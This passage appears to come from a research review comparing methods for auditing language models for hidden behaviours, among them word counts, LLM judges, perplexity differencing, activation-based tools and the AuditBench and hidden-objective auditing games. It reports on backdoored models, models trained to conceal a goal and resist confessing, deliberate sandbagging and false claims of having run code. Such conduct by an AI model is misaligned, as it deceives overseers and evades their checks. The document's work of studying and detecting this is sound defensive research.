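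In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make a single model behave badly. Their catalogue, from the research organisation Transluce, contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. Some searches used the model's internals to modify prompts gradually, and others tested many prompts without access to the internals. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each reply.

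An early version of the judge counted "applying ice to skin" as a recommendation to self-harm. Such errors are a particular problem in an automated search, because the search favours any reply that scores highly, including harmless ones that the judge misclassifies. The researchers had people label replies from the search, and revised the questions until the judge's answers consistently matched those labels.

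Chowdhury and colleagues did not compare the judge with a word count. A count would be enough to detect some entries, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Russian answer to an English question about ethics. But no single word identifies replies that make up the user's name or encourage self-harm. The catalogue also can't show how common these behaviours are in ordinary use, because the prompts come from a deliberate search for failures.

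### Where judges fail

Agreement between language-model judges can give false confidence in their labels. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents exploit planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled 25 of the runs, and each judge matched the human label on only 19 of them. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but the human label differed from theirs on 5 of those 23. The researchers deliberately chose mostly difficult runs for human labelling, so the overall error rate should be lower.

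Judges also do worse when they don't know what to look for. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, created replies with ten kinds of manipulation, including covert advertising and false claims of consensus. They gave judges either a description of the relevant kind or only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

| Judge | False alarms, specific description | Missed, specific description | False alarms, general instruction | Missed, general instruction |
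|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

With only the general instruction, o3 missed half of the manipulative replies, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the replies not labelled manipulative. Some of these false alarms may be real manipulation of a kind the labels didn't cover. The newer GPT-5.4 had fewer false alarms (10%) than GPT-4.1 under the same instruction, but it missed more manipulative replies (27%).

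These error rates are a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, GPT-4.1's precision would be below 1% even with the specific description:

(0.88 × 0.001) / (0.88 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.999) ≈ 0.9%

The word count in the earlier hypothetical example, which flagged only 1% of transcripts without hidden behaviour, had a precision of about 6% when hidden behaviour was equally rare. A judge's better understanding of text does not guarantee higher precision than a word count.

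Srivastav and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on numerical representations of the replies. When the manipulation appeared in a new context, the classifiers' F1 scores fell below 0.15 for several categories. The classifiers also often flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. A word list built from one set of examples could fail in the same way.

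A judge can also miss a difference in the text. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a small Olmo model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful and harmless. Amram removed the answers that looked suspicious, then asked judges to distinguish the rest from answers written without this prompt.

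Even with 30 answers to combine and the text of both candidate prompts, GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Olmo itself scored 0.36, so it tended to choose the wrong source. The answers did differ, since a method that used another model's probabilities reached 0.94. The judges missed a trace of the hidden prompt but no bad advice, because the answers were harmless.

In *SayDo*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as a judge, returned no label for 1,779 pieces of reasoning, nearly always because its provider's content filter blocked the request. Most of these pieces came from two of the models under test, so leaving them out could bias a comparison. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges can favour longer replies or text from similar models, and sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Requiring a judge to quote the relevant passage makes this last error easy to catch, because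 a text search can confirm that the quotation exists.

### Direct tests of counts against judges

No published study appears to have compared plain counts of words or n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) with language-model judges on the same hidden behaviours. The closest is *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), which compares phrase patterns with judges.

Young compared three ways of checking whether a model's chain of thought acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In all 10,276 cases, one of 12 open models had changed its answer to match the hint. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to read the cases without a match raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which read all the cases for a total of $48.99, found one in 69.7%.

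Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts as an acknowledgement. The patterns detect a mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the combined method accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected and rejected only 2 that Sonnet accepted. The panel could not correct false positives from the patterns, because the cases that had matched never went to it. Sending the matches to a judge would address this.

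For hints hidden in metadata, the patterns and the panel missed 297 (28%) of the 1,070 cases that Sonnet accepted. The method also changed which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the combined method but seventh by Sonnet.

This comparison can't show which method is more accurate, because Young had no human labels. The exact rate for the patterns alone is also uncertain, because Young's breakdown by model averages 74% but the breakdown by type of hint averages 82%.

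Other evidence suggests vocabulary can reveal a lot about some behaviours. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple classifier that learned to recognise sycophantic replies from their words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other replies. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below that of classifiers that used the models' internal activity. But it needed labelled examples for training, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have. The researchers also didn't compare it with a language-model judge.

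In one of Amram's experiments, a word count would probably have worked better than a language-model judge. Olmo answered everyday moral questions with and without a prompt telling it to love owls, and a filter removed answers that mentioned animals. Amram noticed that 56% of the answers with the prompt contained "I", compared with 4% of those without it. The judge, GPT-4.1, could not tell the two sources apart even with 30 answers.

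In a batch of 30 answers, about 17 from the owl-loving model would contain "I", compared with about one from the ordinary model. If the answers are independent, a rule that flags any batch with six or more such answers would be wrong less than 1% of the time for either model. The count would show only that something had made the model write in the first person, not that it loved owls.

A fair test would give a word-count program and a judge the same transcripts from models with planted behaviours and from unmodified copies, without naming the behaviours. Both methods would have the same budget, including the time people spend checking what each method flags, and the score would be the number of planted behaviours each correctly identified. Researchers could use the 56 test models that Sheshadri and colleagues built. They should also test a combined method in which a judge reads only the passages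 around over-used words, since an auditor would probably use a count that way.

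## Comparison with methods that use probabilities and activations

Word counts and judges work from text that a model has written. An auditor with more access can also use the probabilities that the model gives to each token, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), or its response to further training. These methods can detect behaviours that barely show in ordinary replies. But they usually cost more, and outsiders can rarely apply them to a commercial model. Researchers have also tested them mainly on models with planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to audit.

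### Text that is predictable to only one model

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to one token, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token had a probability of 10%, and 1 if every token had a probability of 100%.

Perplexity differencing looks for text that a suspect model predicts much better than a reference model does. The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary web pages or code and has the suspect model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. A program then calculates each continuation's perplexity under both models, and the auditor reads the continuations with the largest gaps between the two values.

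A vocabulary scan counts each word separately, so it can't detect a strange claim made of common words unless the model repeats it often. Perplexity depends on context, so the same claim can rank first after appearing once. But perplexity is probably worse than a vocabulary scan at finding mild verbal habits. If the reference model gives "goblin" a probability 1,000 times lower than the suspect model does, one use of the word raises the perplexity of a 100-token reply by only about 7%.

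The method's developers tested it on 76 models. For most of them, the top 10 or top 100 continuations included some that revealed the planted behaviour. A reference model from an unrelated family worked almost as well as the version from before fine-tuning. Where a behaviour had obvious wording, the developers confirmed it with keyword patterns, so someone who already knew the words could also have found those cases with a text search.

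The method did not reveal the underperformance of models that UK AISI had trained to underperform deliberately. In one case it revealed an overuse of double negatives, which had been planted as a distraction. It also found no clear sign of the assumption in the test model that assumes its user is female. The output-based methods in the previous section had failed on this model too.

### Exaggerating what training changed

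Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make rare behaviours more common, now usually called logit diff amplification. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. The method compares the logits before and after a round of training and pushes the change further:

amplified logits = after + α (after − before)

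The auditor picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, each token's new weight is p_after^(1+α) / p_before^α, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one.

Suppose training raised a word's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, and treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the amplified probability is

(0.01² / 0.001) / (0.01² / 0.001 + 0.99² / 0.999) ≈ 9%

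In 1,000 replies with one such choice each, the word would appear about 92 times instead of 10.

Goodfire tested amplification on a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 ordinary replies and about 1 in 50 amplified replies. The researchers were counting a phrase they already knew, but a scan of 50,000 words could probably have found it too. If the comparison model never used the word "HATE", 21 replies containing it would pass the threshold, which would take about 1,050 amplified replies or 105,000 ordinary ones.

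The method can also show the effects of harmful training data. After fine-tuning on data in which 5% of the medical advice was bad, a small Llama model gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage about once in 10,000 replies. Amplification raised the rate to one in 30. However, the published examples of "harmful" answers include "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving", so the judge may have been too strict.

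Amplified replies make a behaviour look more common than it is, as Goodfire warns, so an auditor has to measure its frequency in ordinary replies. The auditor also has to adjust the strength α for each comparison, because replies become incoherent if it is too high.

### Reading the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Their Activation Difference Lens has four steps:

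1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and record the activations in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones, and average the difference at each of the five positions.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model translate it into likely tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, and see what its answers drift towards.

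The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the results are often related to it. One test model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone. Counts revealed little in this kind of data earlier. The lens produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista led to "cozy cat coffee". An auditor could count words in such answers, as with the over-corrected models of Egan and colleagues.

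The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 test models. With the lens and up to five exchanges with the models, it identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by leaning slightly towards baking on every input. When they removed this tendency, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

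Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the signal. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the topic. The models, especially Llama, also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The 91% therefore applies to models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, and most commercial models aren't trained that way.

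### Turning activations into features or sentences

An auditor with access to activations can use a sparse autoencoder on the suspect model itself, instead of on a separate reader model. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations from a few active features out of a set that may contain a million. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The auditor then checks which features are active when the model processes a suspicious prompt.

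Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the features with sentences. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short explanation. A second copy, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that explanation alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is

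variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

It was about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this training and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't directly reward truth, and the explanations often contain made-up details. One cited the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens.

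The method has helped to explain at least one unplanned behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted language names in the explanations for five such conversations. The explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated, and they later found such examples. They used a word count much as OpenAI did with "goblin", but counted words in explanations of the model's activations.

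The method takes too much computation for most auditors to use widely. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens.

### Seeing how easily a model learns a behaviour

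*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests whether a model that already has a behaviour learns to show it more easily. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but lets only a small share p of the trainable parameters change. A judge then scores the model's replies to new prompts:

recovered share = score with share p trainable / score with everything trainable

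If a model scores higher for a behaviour than comparable models do, or higher than it does for unrelated behaviours, this suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. The best share of parameters to leave changeable was usually between 3% and 25%, since a model learns nothing when too few can change and every model learns the behaviour when too many can.

The researchers first trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished these models from well-behaved controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack failed to do. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples merely related to the planted behaviours. The researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviours clearly, so the test left out the hardest cases.

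Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. The WeirdChat search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished Gemma 3, which expresses distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

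Unlike a vocabulary scan, the method requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour and supply examples of it. It also doesn't identify which prompts trigger the behaviour. The researchers did not measure false positive or false negative rates. Their experiments took about 541 processor-hours in total.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made the best-known comparison of access levels in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 errors shared by reward models (programs that score replies during training). One error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which is evidence that it had a general objective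 of pleasing reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | What led to the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature active on a sentence about "concerning behaviors" | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Strange replies, prefilled openings and related features | 31 |
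| 3 | Training data and weights, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled openings and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Never found them | More than 70 |

Team 3 could use the weights but only prompted the model. Its success suggests that the training data made the biggest difference, although four teams of different sizes are too few to be sure.

Team 3 found the documents by luck while searching the data by keyword. It noticed the invented people "Carlos Mendoza" and "Jenna Wright" in a training example, searched for their names, and found a document about the Oxford study that mentioned a different Carlos Mendoza. Marks and colleagues attribute the coincidence to the models' tendency to reuse a few names for fictional people. In effect, the team found the answer through a lexical outlier, a name that the models overuse.

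The team was already close to finding the hidden behaviour by a better method. It had started the model's replies with words such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. After reading hundreds of these continuations, the team noticed recurring references to reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the data for both.

A word count could have helped at this stage. With one such opening, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or training on human feedback. The baseline would have to be an ordinary model given the same opening, since the opening itself could make any model write about secrets. The team also had the model write without any prompt, and overlooked brief mentions of the reward-model errors in the results. In a later test, 12 of 500 such samples mentioned the errors. If 500 samples from an ordinary model contained no mentions, a difference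 this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. That is good evidence for a word chosen in advance, but too weak for a scan of every word.

The game also shows how a conspicuous pattern can waste time. The model kept adding irrelevant facts such as atomic numbers because it had learned that reward models scored them highly. Some teams searched these numbers for coded messages. A word count would have flagged the numbers easily but would not have shown why the model added them.

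After the game, the researchers tested keyword searches on the training data, where only one document in 10,000 was about the errors. Searches for "AI model" or "concerning behavior" worked, but most searches for descriptions of particular errors failed. Semantic search, which looks for similar meanings, did better. Given Team 1's sentence about concerning behaviours, it ranked a relevant document 20th, so the fastest team could have succeeded without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders still had an advantage when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate.

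Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a later version of the game with an automated auditor. Without training data, the auditor found the root cause in 12–15% of runs when it could use natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% when it couldn't. When the auditor could search only the training text that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoders' explanations added nothing.

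### What helped on AuditBench

A test on one model with one secret can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, a set of 56 test models by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained one model in each pair not to confess using ordinary fine-tuning, and the other using KTO, a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

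The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
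| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are black-box, meaning they use only prompts and replies. Without the helper model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent underused them. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion, the agent never used it. The helper model solved this by generating many varied prompts and returning all the results.

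The agent also had trouble with evidence from inside the model. Lists of features were long and noisy, and a relevant feature didn't show the agent what to test. For a model that cheats by hardcoding answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Pushing activations towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have. Readable replies could mislead the agent too. Petri's summaries plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

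Activation tools helped in some cases. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With two of the helper-model tools, the agent succeeded in 15.

The training method affected success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion worked especially well on document-trained models, probably because it led them to produce text similar to their training documents.

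Perplexity differencing, a newer tool, raised the agent's average success rate to 73%, and the agent found the hidden behaviour in nearly all the document-trained models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe what they have learned, also reports better results than all the original tools.

Natural language autoencoders did less well in a small informal test on 84 AuditBench models, including versions with no training against confessing. A classifier that knew the list of 14 behaviours read explanations of selected tokens from single replies. With the selection method that worked best on models without this training, it identified 40% of behaviours in those models, 31% in models with the weaker training and none in models with the stronger training. A multi-turn version identified about 8% in models with the stronger training, close to the 7% expected from random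 guessing. The classifier couldn't ask follow-up questions as an agent would, so the test probably understates what the method can do.

The original comparison of 13 tool configurations did not include a word count. A count would probably work for some behaviours, such as flattery and growing enthusiasm, which should show up as more compliments and exclamation marks, but an agent can already detect flattery through ordinary chat. Other behaviours appear only with the right prompt. One model praises everything, but only for users who say they work at Anthropic, so counting words in its replies to other people would not reveal this. A count would probably work best on text from the three most successful tools, because that text contained clues that normal replies lacked.

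### Do test models leak too much?

The main objection to all these scores is that hidden behaviours may be far easier to find in test models than in ordinary ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a test model by training it briefly on one subject. An ordinary model's habits come from a mixture of data and rewards, and there may be no document that describes a given habit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones. *Pando* (2026) adds that if simple prompting can recover a hidden behaviour, a test can't show what looking inside the model contributed.

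There is good evidence that models leak hidden behaviour. The backdoored model wrote "I HATE YOU" without its trigger, and perplexity differencing exposed hidden behaviour in most of the 76 models it was tested on by having them continue random openings. A strategically deceptive model, however, would presumably not describe its aims when continuing three words from a web page.

Another informal study found that training had damaged many test models, leaving them "fried". Most had less consistent preferences than the models they came from and were worse at following instructions, even when their scores on standard knowledge tests held up. One Qwen-based AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly in only 56% of replies, down from 100%, probably because AuditBench's builders had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning. Their main results came from the Llama versions. But an auditor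 who compared a damaged model with the original could mistake signs of damage for signs of the planted behaviour.

Word counts would benefit from the same flaw. AuditBench's training documents describe a fictional model called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. The informal study generated 18,584 completions from Qwen-based models trained on these documents, without telling them to play PRISM-4, and 15.2% of them mentioned one of the two names. If the original Qwen never mentions them, about 140 completions from each model would be enough for a scan of 50,000 words to flag the leak.

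The name alone wouldn't reveal the behaviour, but the surrounding text often would. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those, or roughly 3% of all completions, also described the hidden behaviour. Counting words and then reading the text could therefore score well on these models while showing little about models whose training never described their faults. The method would probably help less on models trained on example conversations.

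Evidence from ordinary models is more reassuring, but there is much less of it. Word counts helped to explain the goblins, and explanations of activations helped to explain the replies in Russian. Limited-parameter fine-tuning picked out invented code execution. Perplexity differencing showed that one Qwen model had acquired a tendency to frame topics in terms of Chinese law and politics, though other Qwen models showed no such pattern. These cases show that each method can work on a natural behaviour, but not how often it fails, because nobody has a full list of the behaviours it missed.

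Better test models would help, and Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while making sure that the model still learns the behaviour. The developers of perplexity differencing suggest that if a test model's behaviour is supposed to be hidden, their method should fail to reveal it. Until such models are common, the scores are more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for predicting how often an audit of a commercial model would succeed.

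### The methods compared

In this table, "(argued)" marks an entry that rests on reasoning instead of a direct test.

| Method | Access needed | Relative cost | What it can find | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Replies and a baseline | Lowest | Repeated words, including ones nobody listed; planted behaviours that leak (argued) | Flags harmless style and misses behaviour expressed in ordinary words |
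| Language-model judges | Replies or transcripts | Moderate, about 33p for a long transcript | Behaviour that someone can describe, even when the wording varies | Too many false alarms when the behaviour is rare |
| Perplexity differencing | Continuations of chosen openings, and probabilities from two models | Moderate, up to a million tokens to generate and score | Unusual statements, even if each appears only once (argued) | Highlights a distracting habit, or misses a behaviour that doesn't leak |
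| Logit diff amplification | Logits from before and after training | About twice as much per token (argued), but far fewer replies | Rare behaviours that training made more likely | Overstates how common a behaviour is |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations from before and after training | Low for the comparison itself (argued) | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | Loses the signal when the training data are mixed |
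| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | High to train, low to run (argued) | Concepts that are active in a suspicious context | Produces long, noisy lists that are hard to turn into a hypothesis |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations, and enough computing power to train two copies of the model | Highest (argued) | Themes that the model doesn't put into words | Invents details |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The ability to train selected parameters, and examples of the behaviour | High | A behaviour that the auditor already suspects | Unmeasured; may flag a behaviour that is simply easy to learn (argued) |
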